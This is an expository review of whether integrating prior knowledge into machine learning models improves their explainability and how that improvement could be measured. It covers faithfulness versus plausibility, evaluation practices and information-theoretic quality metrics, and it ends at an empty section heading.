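# Measuring whether prior knowledge makes a machine learning model easier to explain

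## What it means to add prior knowledge to a model or its explanations

A machine learning model is a function that a computer program fits to examples. To build one that scores loan applications, a bank supplies past applications and their outcomes, and the program adjusts the function until it reproduces those outcomes well. Hospitals use such models to read scans, and courts in the United States use them to estimate whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Many of these models are neural networks, in which a huge number of numerical weights jointly determine each output, and nobody can tell from the weights why one applicant passed and another failed. Researchers in explainable machine learning try to explain such results. Some add knowledge from outside the data, such as an expert's rule or a database of medical terms, expecting this to improve the explanations.

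### Explanations of a model

The field has no agreed definition of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if it can be explained to people in terms they understand, but concede that explanation itself still lacks a formal definition. *Harnessing Prior Knowledge for Explainable Machine Learning*, a survey by Beckh, Müller and colleagues, offers a workable definition by treating an explanation as the answer to a why-question. The right answer then depends on who asks, since a clinician and a patient need different accounts of the same diagnosis. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, insists that an explanation must describe how the model works rather than how the world works. If a loan model relies on postcodes, a correct explanation names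 the postcode, even if postcodes have little to do with repayment.

People can read some models directly. Rudin's example is a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from a person's age and number of past crimes. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use for the same purpose and that needs more than 130 inputs. But a decision tree is only readable when it is small, as Beckh and colleagues point out, and even a tiny model is opaque if its inputs mean nothing to people. For models that nobody can read, developers use an explanation method, a separate procedure that explains the trained model's output.

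One type of explanation, a feature attribution, gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache get positive scores and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap. The Lamarr Institute's *Improving explainable Machine Learning through additional knowledge* shows a heatmap for a model that correctly recognises a train, with most of the influence on the tracks.

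A surrogate is a simple model that people can read in place of the complicated one it imitates. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a surrogate for one case at a time. It makes many copies of the patient's record with some entries removed, runs the original model on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the real record. Formally, LIME minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) over simple models g. Here f is the original model, L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood π of the case, and Ω penalises complexity, for example the number of features with a non-zero weight. The weights of g are the feature attribution.

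Counterfactuals describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) gives the example of a rejected applicant who might learn that the bank's model would have approved the loan had their income been $10,000 higher. A rule states a condition and the output that follows from it, so Rudin's three-rule list is both a model and its own explanation. Concepts are named properties that people already use. The models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) grade arthritis in knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then computing the grade from those findings alone. A radiologist can check which of the predicted findings is wrong.

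### Prior knowledge and its forms

*Informed Machine Learning*, a survey by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), provides the standard definitions. It defines knowledge as "validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts". Knowledge is prior if it exists before the learning starts and separately from the training data. Informed machine learning is learning from both data and prior knowledge that the developers explicitly integrate. An engineer who only uses experience to pick input columns is doing ordinary machine learning.

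The survey distinguishes eight formal representations, of which four recur in work on explanations:

- Logic rules, for example that an animal which flies and lays eggs is a bird.
- Knowledge graphs, which store facts as nodes and labelled links: "man", "wears", "shirt".
- Equations and inequalities, for example that water deep in a lake is at least as dense as water nearer the surface.
- Human feedback, such as an expert's mark on the part of an image that ought not to matter.

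Equations are the clearest example of how prior knowledge enters learning. A program normally searches for the function f with the smallest total error on the labelled examples, plus a general penalty on complexity. Von Rueden and colleagues describe adding a term, λₖLₖ(f(x), x), where Lₖ measures how far the model's outputs violate the known equation and λₖ sets the weight given to that violation. In the lake case, the term grows whenever the model predicts denser water above than below. The term is calculated from the inputs and the model's outputs, without labels, so it can constrain the model even where nobody has taken measurements.

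A user's background knowledge is separate from the knowledge added to a model or its explanations. The doctor who reads the flu explanation judges it using medical training that nobody put into the model. The literature does not always make this distinction. *ReasonX* (2026), for example, uses "background" and "prior" as synonyms for any relevant information that does not explicitly emerge from the data. But the user's knowledge and the added knowledge can vary independently, so a knowledge graph of drug interactions may help a pharmacist understand an explanation without helping a patient.

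### Three routes for the knowledge

Beckh and colleagues collected papers that integrate prior knowledge and claim to improve explainability, though many never measure the improvement. They sort the papers by where they add the knowledge. Knowledge graphs and human feedback are the most common forms of knowledge in the collection. Only two papers use logic rules, and none uses simulations or differential equations.

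The first route puts knowledge into the learning pipeline, whether in the training data, the model's structure, the learning algorithm or a check on the finished model's outputs. *Explainable Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs for Recommendation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) does this for music and film recommendations by joining records of what each user had played or rated to a graph of facts about singers, albums, directors and so on. To decide whether to recommend the song "Castle on the Hill" to a user named Alice, the system extracts paths through the graph that connect the two. One path runs from Alice to "Shape of You", which she has played, to its singer Ed Sheeran, and on to "Castle on the Hill". Another runs through a second listener, Tony, who played both songs. A neural network scores each path, and a weighted pooling step combines the scores into one prediction, giving high-scoring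 paths more weight. The user can read the top-scoring path as the reason for the recommendation, but cannot see why it scored highest, because the network that scores the paths is not legible.

The second route leaves the model as it is and adds the knowledge to the explanation method. A standard counterfactual method searches for the smallest change to the input that flips the model's output, but that change may be impossible. The applicant might learn that they should be three years younger, or hold a master's degree at their present age. Mahajan and colleagues use causal knowledge to rule out such advice, since age cannot fall and a degree takes years. They replace the usual distance between the old and new inputs with one based on causal relationships. Under this distance, a feature with known causes has to stay close to the value that those causes would produce in the counterfactual,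 rather than to its original value. When nobody can write the constraint down, the method learns it from people who mark proposed counterfactuals as feasible or not. *ReasonX* is a recent example of this route that takes knowledge as linear constraints.

The third route uses explanations to change how a model is trained. In a public collection of skin images, about half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancerous ones do. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, present heatmaps in which an ordinary neural network relies on the patches as a sign that a lesion is harmless. To build this discovery into the network, they located the patches by colour and added a training penalty that pushed the patches' importance score towards zero. On test images without patches, the F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms,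 rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the images with patches out of the training data gave 0.59, so most of the gain was available without any explanation. These scores measure the quality of the predictions and cannot show whether doctors understand the corrected model better.

Retrieval-augmented generation is now an everyday example with language models. A system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the language model, which writes an answer with citations. This is nearest to the first route, except that the knowledge is added when the model answers rather than during training. Some systems retrieve from a knowledge graph instead. *XGRAG* (2026) describes a method for explaining their answers by altering the graph's nodes and links and observing which changes affect the answer. Such a test is necessary because citations can be misleading. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points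 out that a model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to fit.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

That possibility illustrates the difference between faithfulness and plausibility, which any test of explanations must take into account. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with people's views, or a body of knowledge, about the right reasons for that output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many papers conflate the two. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

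An explanation can be faithful to a model even when readers find it implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, LIME attributed the output to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The explanation is implausible because no reader would accept these words as signs of atheism, but there is good reason to think it is faithful. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages from outside the newsgroups, which is consistent with the model having learned the quirks of message headers. An explanation of the same output that highlighted "God" and "church" would convince most readers but hide the model's reliance on those quirks.

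An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs but be unfaithful to how the model works. Rudin describes a surrogate that predicts re-arrest from race, although the original model uses only age and criminal history. Race is correlated with these features in the data, so the surrogate's outputs match the model's well, but race is not the reason for the model's predictions.

Citations allow a direct test of whether a model used the knowledge it was given. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a language model five passages and asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered correctly and cited the article on Heath Ledger. They then added four words from the model's answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still available.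 On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for between 9% and 15% of cited sentences; on a fourth set, based on web pages, it did so for 3%. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, earlier reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. The figures are hard to compare because the earlier study used a much larger model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Even the lower rates mean that a citation to supplied knowledge is weak evidence that the model used it.

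Prior knowledge makes this distinction more important because it tends to move explanations closer to what people already believe. Beckh and colleagues think this danger is greatest on the second route, where the explanation changes but the model does not. How serious it is depends on the type of explanation. A counterfactual that flips the model's output is true of the model whether or not it is feasible, so Mahajan and colleagues' constraints only choose among true statements. But if a method shifts a heatmap's scores towards the regions that doctors consider relevant, the heatmap can look better while describing the model less accurately.

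### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In the most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or part of it. For the skin-cancer model, dermatologists would decide on biopsies with and without the explanations, and the experimenter would count their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend explanations written by people as a baseline. Such studies are expensive and experts are scarce, but they directly test whether the explanations help with the task the system is meant to support.

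Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In a harder variant, they say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output.

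Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. A program computes a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, the number of features in an explanation, or the share of a heatmap's importance that falls on the coloured patches. This is inexpensive and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, but they also accept it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Without that validation, a drop from twenty features to five shows that the explanation is shorter, but not whether anyone understands the model better.

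## Why the gain in explainability is usually not measured

Many papers that add prior knowledge to a model and call the result more explainable report no evaluation at any of these levels. In *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021), the first version of their survey, Beckh, Müller and colleagues call evaluation the biggest current challenge in explainability, particularly determining how much adding knowledge improves a model. They found that papers often don't measure the quality of explanations, and that there is no standard measure among those that do.

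Four papers in the survey offer different kinds of evidence about explainability. Choi and colleagues used a medical classification to help predict patients' future illnesses, and reported that plots of their model's internal representations were more concise than those of competing models. Balayan and colleagues compared explanations with known correct ones and reported that expert feedback improved them by more than 13%. Lakkaraju and colleagues let users choose which features to explore, and the users seemed to understand the model's logic better and faster. Sokol and Flach found that users were generally satisfied with interactive explanations but disliked being unable to argue with them. There is no way to convert a more concise plot into faster understanding or greater satisfaction, so Beckh and colleagues could not tell which forms of knowledge, or which ways of adding it, work best.

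In the 2021 text, Beckh and colleagues use three broad levels because they lack a formalism: inherently interpretable models, models with interpretable components, and black boxes. These levels describe how a system is built. The music recommender of Wang and colleagues, which shows a readable path but scores it with an unreadable network, would belong to the middle level. It would remain there even if its developers doubled the size of the graph, or if no listener understood any of the paths. In the 2023 version, Beckh and colleagues drop the three levels but still cite the lack of a formalism. They also call standard evaluation procedures "mandatory" for explanation methods that use prior knowledge, though such procedures did not yet exist.

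### How often researchers evaluate explanations

Explainability research in general has the same problem, though estimates of the share of papers that test their methods with people vary widely. The lowest comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a close variant. A narrower search kept the 253 that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The team read these, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

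The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound. The narrower search looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but the list did not include "study". It would therefore miss abstracts that report a "user study" without using a listed phrase, abstracts that mention only "participants" or "radiologists", and papers that describe their experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers. They respond that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but they did not estimate the error. A different keyword screen, in *XAI Evaluation Metrics* (2023), found some kind of evaluation metric in about 884 of 6,122 articles, or 14%.

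Reviews that examine the papers themselves find more human studies. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, and only 23% of those studies involved domain experts, which is about 5% of all the papers. A quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% of the papers, while 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. The share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the period, but the share with user studies stayed near 20%.

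The quantitative evaluations were often narrow. In 73 papers, the authors measured only one property of their explanations, often plausibility, which is agreement with existing knowledge and beliefs. Plausibility is a poor measure for testing the effect of prior knowledge, which tends to raise it anyway.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% included a user study and 11% formally defined their goal. The researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the 11% figures could be quite inaccurate. They also don't show a decline from the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found, because the two teams chose different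 conferences and selected papers differently.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites a review of 381 papers in which only 5% focused explicitly on evaluation. The figure comes from a 2022 survey and probably goes back to a 2018 review by Adadi and Berrada, for which Nauta and colleagues give the same percentage, so it is weak evidence about current practice. The two reviews that examined the papers' contents are a better guide, and they suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of papers at the main conferences include a user study.

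### Counts for methods that use prior knowledge

There seems to be no comparable count for knowledge-graph, neuro-symbolic or physics-informed methods as a whole. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with logic, so their developers often present them as explainable. But *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a survey of 191 studies, describes explainability as less evident than accuracy, recall or precision, and urges caution even where the logic is readable. There was little to count for physics-informed models because Beckh and colleagues' collection includes none based on differential equations or simulations.

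The most detailed evidence comes from biology. In a visible neural network, developers use databases of genes and pathways to decide which units to connect, so that a hidden unit stands for a particular gene or biological process. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on such networks and found no standard terminology, tools or benchmarks. Without a shared benchmark, two teams that each report an interpretable network cannot tell whose is easier to interpret.

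*Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* gives numbers for a neighbouring field, where only some of the models contain prior knowledge. Of 59 studies that trained a model on labelled cases, 25 checked whether the results were biologically plausible, for instance by testing whether the genes a model selected cluster in known pathways. Two looked for the same biology in an outside data source, and only one tested whether the explanations were stable, faithful or robust. When researchers evaluated their results, they nearly always checked whether the results fit what biologists already believe.

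### No correct explanation to compare with

This preference for plausibility has a practical cause. A developer can check a prediction against a label, but checking an explanation the same way would require a record of how the model reached its output. Developers who had that record would not need an explanation method. Beckh and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge might help, because a model trained with knowledge of how to get from input to output may learn a method that people can follow. Someone would still have to test whether the model uses that method.

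Researchers tend to compare explanations with what experts know. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 studies of brain scans, found that 26 did not validate their explanations and 31 did so only qualitatively, often by comparing the highlighted brain regions with those in earlier publications. The other 18 compared their explanations quantitatively with some form of ground truth. For example, where patients had scans from before and after they developed Alzheimer's disease, researchers could subtract one from the other to map the change. Such a map shows where the disease changed the brain, but not what the model relied on. If the model relied on a quirk of the scanner, a faithful heatmap would highlight the quirk and score badly against the map.

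People who use explanation methods in their work have the same difficulty. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Fifteen of the 34 had compared explanations with expert knowledge, four had run a user study, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Even so, about three quarters of the respondents found the methods at least moderately helpful.

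### Different audiences prefer different explanations

Even with a record of the model's reasoning, a researcher would have to decide whom the explanation is for. Stefanowski describes a survey by Zofia Frackowiak, a master's student, in which 148 people chose the best heatmaps for photographs of familiar animals. Overall they preferred the method ProtoPNet, which received 1,045 points against 763 for ACE and 643 for RISE. But respondents who had never used explanation methods preferred ACE, and ACE also won for pictures of bison. A ranking of explanations can therefore change with the audience and the input, though this survey recorded only which heatmaps people liked, not whether they understood the network.

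Prior knowledge that makes a model easier to explain to pharmacists may not make it easier to explain to patients. A team would need to test several groups of participants to make a general claim, so the study would cost more.

### The cost of studies with people

Even Frackowiak's modest survey needed a pilot study, a search for animals that everyone would recognise, and a common graphic style for three methods that draw heatmaps differently. Studies with specialists are harder still. For example, only trained clinicians can judge a heatmap that picks out shrinkage in a region of the brain, and they have little time. Some of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found had only two or three experts. Thirteen did not report the number of participants, and in many the main question was little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

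Some researchers also object to user studies on principle. Nauta and colleagues collect their arguments. The most serious is that participants favour simple explanations close to their expectations, which penalises methods that describe the network more accurately. This is a good objection to asking people which explanation they prefer, but it is weaker against forward simulation, where a simple but misleading explanation should lead participants to the wrong prediction. Another objection is that participants are biased and hard to recruit. Suh and colleagues reply that the standard datasets for testing accuracy also contain human biases and took a long time to build, yet the field still uses them.

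The cost of trials with doctors or judges convincingly explains why there are few of them. It does not explain why a third of the papers reviewed by Nauta and colleagues offered only selected examples, since computing an automated metric would have added little expense.

### Accuracy is easier to score

In the 1980s the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning by both its predictive accuracy and how well people could understand what the machine had learned. His most demanding criterion, which he called ultra-strong, required that people perform better after learning from the machine. Later definitions mostly kept only accuracy, because anyone with a labelled test set can compute it.

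Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could develop methods before theory because predictions measurably improved, so everyone could see which methods worked. Explainability research has no such measure of progress, so they reject the view that it can mature in the same way and expect more new methods to add to the confusion.

Researchers in informed machine learning are more tempted to rely on accuracy, because prior knowledge often improves predictions or reduces the amount of data a model needs. They can publish that improvement and make the claim about explanations in the discussion without measuring it. Beckh and colleagues note that the standard account of informed machine learning treats explainability as a possible side effect.

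### Readable parts in an unreadable system

Many authors think no test is necessary because the knowledge itself is readable. Beckh and colleagues reason this way at one point, arguing that adding knowledge as an interpretable component makes the whole pipeline more interpretable. They describe a network by Ma and Zhang, whose units stand for genes and biological functions, as easily intelligible for that reason. But a biologist can learn from a unit's label only what the designers meant the unit to represent, not what it computes after training or how thousands of labelled units combine into one output.

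Suh and colleagues found the same assumption when they recorded why papers had no human evaluation. Some authors wrote that their method was explainable by design. Others said they had trained the model on data from people, which is close to claiming that people will understand any model built with human knowledge. Suh and colleagues mention earlier research in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about their understanding of methods they had helped to create. If such overconfidence is common, the experts who supplied the knowledge are the wrong people to judge whether it made the model easier to understand.

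*What's meant by explainable model* (2023) found that many papers take a similar shortcut with explanation methods. They call a model explainable after running a popular software library on it, without evaluating what the library produced. Jacovi and Goldberg want supposedly interpretable-by-design models to meet the same standard of evidence as methods that explain a model afterwards. That standard seems right for prior knowledge too, since a readable rule may have little influence on the model's output.

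### Whether there is one thing to measure

Zachary Lipton doubts that "interpretability" names anything a study could measure. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), he argues that researchers use the word for several different properties: a person can work through the entire model, each component makes sense separately, the training algorithm is well understood, or a separate method supplies explanations afterwards. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, every link in a knowledge graph with a million links may be readable, but nobody could work through them all. Adding such a graph might make a model's components more interpretable and the whole model less so.

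Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that if "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, nobody can establish that a technical feature provides it. She adds that people usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve it. For example, a bank worried about discrimination could compare its model's errors across groups of applicants without explaining individual decisions.

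The best reply is to measure performance on a specific task instead of explainability in general. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask authors to state what they are explaining and to whom, and then to measure whether people do the task better with the explanation. For example, Rieger and colleagues trained a skin-cancer model to ignore coloured patches. The claim that this made the model more explainable is too vague to test, but a study could test whether dermatologists predict the corrected model's outputs from its heatmaps more accurately than they predict the original model's outputs from its own.

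Krishnan could fairly respond that such an experiment measures prediction by dermatologists, and that the word "interpretability" adds nothing. Someone judging a particular system can accept this, because the dermatologists' performance is what matters. The greater loss is that results for different tasks can't be compared. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want a single universal benchmark, so a result for dermatologists cannot be added to one for loan officers, and no number can express how much prior knowledge improves explainability in general. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar that tried to limit this loss by developing experiment designs that other teams can reuse. If several teams ran the same design with different kinds of knowledge, they could at least compare results within one task.

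Some explanations are meant only to help people understand the model, with no further task. Others serve scientific discovery, and Suh and colleagues accept that these may not need a broad user study, since experts can check a proposed principle directly. But confirming that the principle holds in nature does not show that the model uses it.

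## Choosing a definition of quality that accounts for what the user knows

A pharmacist and a patient can learn different amounts from the same explanation, so several researchers have defined a good explanation with a formula that includes the reader's knowledge. They disagree about whether that knowledge consists of facts about the case, familiar vocabulary, expectations about the model, or the ability to draw conclusions.

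### Information about the prediction

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, measure how far an explanation reduces the user's uncertainty about the model's output. Information theory expresses uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. If H(ŷ | u) is the uncertainty about a prediction ŷ for a user with background u, then the value of an explanation e is

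I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e).

This is the conditional mutual information between e and ŷ given u. *Learning to Explain* (2018) used mutual information to choose explanations but did not condition on u, so an explanation got the same score for every reader.

We can see what u changes in a model whose inputs are two fair coin flips, a and b, each 0 or 1. The model outputs ŷ = a XOR b, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The explanation tells the user the value of b.

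| What the user already knows | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after hearing b | Value of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flip | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| a | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| b | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both flips | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Knowing b determines the output for a user who already knows a, but leaves both outputs equally likely for a user who doesn't. A score that ignored u would be zero for b, which would rule out b even for the user who knows a and needs b to determine the output.

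In Jung and Nardelli's formula, u is a summary of the case that the user derives from the same features the model uses. It might be a rough prediction from a simple rule, or a noticeable property such as the spacing of the eyes in a photograph of a face. The formula accounts for what the user knows about the case better than for what they know about the model. Only someone who knows that the model computes XOR can gain the one bit in the table. The formula gives the same score for a user who knows a and hears b but doesn't know how the model combines them, even though that user learns nothing about the output.

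To estimate the value, a researcher needs the features, the prediction ŷ and the user's own summary u for many cases. Jung and Nardelli simplify the calculation by assuming that the features follow a joint normal distribution, that ŷ and u are weighted sums of them, and that an explanation names only a few features. The value is then ½ log(σ²₁/σ²₂), where σ²₁ is the variance of ŷ given u, and σ²₂ is its variance given both u and the named features. Regressing ŷ on u and a small number of features gives the best explanation. Jung and Nardelli's demonstration, which involved no users, predicts the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from nearby pixels. For u they used the average brightness of the nearby pixels, which someone experienced with images might consider a reasonable summary.

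The formula has two weaknesses for testing prior knowledge. First, an explanation that repeats the output removes all uncertainty and gets the highest possible score, so the set of permitted explanations has to exclude it. Second, an explanation can add little if users can already predict the model. Suppose added medical knowledge makes a model behave as doctors expect. H(ŷ | u) falls before anyone reads an explanation, so the explanations score lower even though the model has become easier to understand. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) avoids this second problem by scoring the model itself, with a lower H(ŷ | u) meaning a more explainable model. A hate-speech detector would score well if its outputs followed closely from the keywords a user looks for. A team testing added knowledge should therefore report the uncertainty before the explanation as well as how much the explanation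 reduces it.

### Users who cannot draw every conclusion

Conditional mutual information assumes that users draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of intercepted, encrypted messages to illustrate the problem. By the standard measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but someone without the key learns nothing from them.

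Taken literally, the assumption implies that every explanation is worth zero bits when u includes all the model's inputs, because ŷ then follows from u. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a similar result for decisions in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They show that an ideal reasoner who has the features and the prediction cannot decide better after receiving an explanation computed from them. Explanations help people because they do not work out everything that follows from what they know.

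Xu and colleagues replace the ideal reasoner with a set V of predictors that the user can apply. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V achieves when predicting Y from X, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Conditional probing* (2021) adds a baseline B that the user already has, giving I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | X, B). Both terms include B, so repeating B in X does not increase the result.

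In the coin example, suppose a user knows both a and b but can only combine them in a weighted sum. No choice of weights brings this user's average surprise about a XOR b below one bit. If the user is also told whether both flips came up 1, a weighted sum that includes this fact can reproduce the output exactly, as a + b − 2ab, so the explanation is worth one bit to this user. An ideal reasoner gains nothing from it, because they can already derive that fact from a and b.

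To estimate V-information, researchers train one predictor with the explanation and another without it, then compare them on the same cases. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes reliable with enough data if V is not too complex. Choosing V is much harder. For a pharmacist, V should contain the inferences that pharmacists can make, but nobody has a list of those. In practice researchers choose a neural network, so the score measures how much the explanation helps that network.

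Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, apply the idea to written rationales, which are sentences giving reasons for an answer. They want no credit for restating the answer, so their baseline is a vacuous rationale that only joins the question to it. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale says that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. One language model, g′, learns to predict the answer y from the vacuous rationale b. Another, g, also sees the real rationale r. The score is

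REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y).

If g′ gives the answer a probability of 0.4 and g gives it 0.8, the rationale supplies one bit. A negative score means the rationale made the answer less likely.

Chen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate rationales from four sources for 230 commonsense questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers did, while two older metrics based on accuracy swapped two of them. For GPT-3's rationales, REV's results matched people's judgments of whether the rationale supported the answer in 80% of cases. But these were high-quality rationales for correct answers, so a metric that rated almost every rationale as supportive might also have matched often. REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. Two language models had similar average REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99, although one answered 77% of the questions correctly and the other 59%.

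REV can still score a restated answer above useful facts. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested it on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. REV gave the facts that people had written a score of −0.038, and gave 0.147 to a sentence that simply stated the answer. They attribute this to the baseline, which already contains the answer. If g′ can recover the answer from the baseline, useful facts can add almost nothing. Their alternative trains the evaluating model to ignore words that give the answer away. It scored the facts at 0.115 and the bare answer at 0.038.

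Neither metric distinguishes between readers, because the baseline is the same for everyone. A researcher could put a patient's knowledge into B, but would first have to find out what the patient knows. *ELI-Why* (2025) describes a study in which users report this directly. In this study, an explanation counts as informative if it introduces concepts that are new to the user and connect well with what they already know. If nothing is new, the user gets a version written for a higher level of education. If the new concepts do not connect, they get a version for a lower level. This method adapts to the individual, but it relies on self-reports and does not measure how much information an explanation provides.

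### Familiarity as a cost

A developer can also use the user's knowledge to choose the explanation. In *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022) select the explanation with the lowest total penalty, which combines an ordinary penalty for poor quality with one for incompatibility with the user's knowledge. They treat prior knowledge and user knowledge as the same thing, which is true in their method because the developer finds out what the user knows and supplies it to the explanation method.

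Their example is a patient at risk of diabetes. An ordinary counterfactual might recommend lowering blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eating 50 g more carbohydrate. A patient who thinks in terms of weight and exercise would do better with advice to run for 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg. If E is the set of features the patient knows, the cost of moving from the actual case x to a counterfactual e is

cost(e) = ‖x − e‖² + λ‖x − e‖²_Ē,

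where the first term is the squared distance over all features and the second counts only the features outside E.

The weight λ sets how much extra change in familiar features is acceptable to avoid changing unfamiliar ones. Suppose one counterfactual changes an unfamiliar feature by one unit, for a penalty of 1 + λ, and another changes a familiar feature by two units, for a penalty of 4. The method selects the unfamiliar change if λ is below 3 and the familiar one if λ is above 3. At λ = 0, the user's knowledge has no effect. At very large values, the method changes unfamiliar features only when changing familiar features alone cannot flip the output.

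Nobody has measured the right value of λ, the weight given to incompatibility. Jeyasothy and colleagues used 4, 1 and 6 for three datasets, "chosen to observe interesting results". In their breast cancer results, the choice of λ determines which explanations count as better. The nearest counterfactuals had an average squared distance of 8.82 and an incompatibility of 7.27. Counterfactuals that changed only familiar features had a distance of 22.42 and no incompatibility, though none existed for 11% of cases. Adding the distance to λ times the incompatibility gives a total, where lower is better. The familiar-only counterfactuals have the lower total when λ is 6 (22.42 against 52.41), but the nearest ones do when λ is 1 (16.09 against 22.42). The order reverses at a λ of about 1.9.

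Jeyasothy and colleagues' own method had the lowest cost, 18.24, but it searches for the lowest cost, so this result only confirms that the search works. It does not show better understanding, because the formula uses distances and a list of features without measuring what anyone understood. The list, which stood in for the user's knowledge, came from the features in a small decision tree rather than from people. To connect cost with understanding, a researcher would have to show people counterfactuals chosen with different values of λ and test their understanding, for example by forward simulation. Jeyasothy and colleagues leave experiments with real users to future work.

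They also point out that compatibility can have opposite meanings. An explanation can stay within the features the user knows, or complement that knowledge by using others. For a surrogate model, the incompatibility term counts unfamiliar features under the first meaning and familiar features under the second. An explanation that uses only two features, both familiar, would score a perfect 0 on the first count and 2 on the second. Conditional mutual information favours complementing, since repeating a known fact adds no bits. Part of the conflict comes from two senses of "know". The diabetic patient can understand what weight means without knowing the weight at which the model's output would change.

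### Description length

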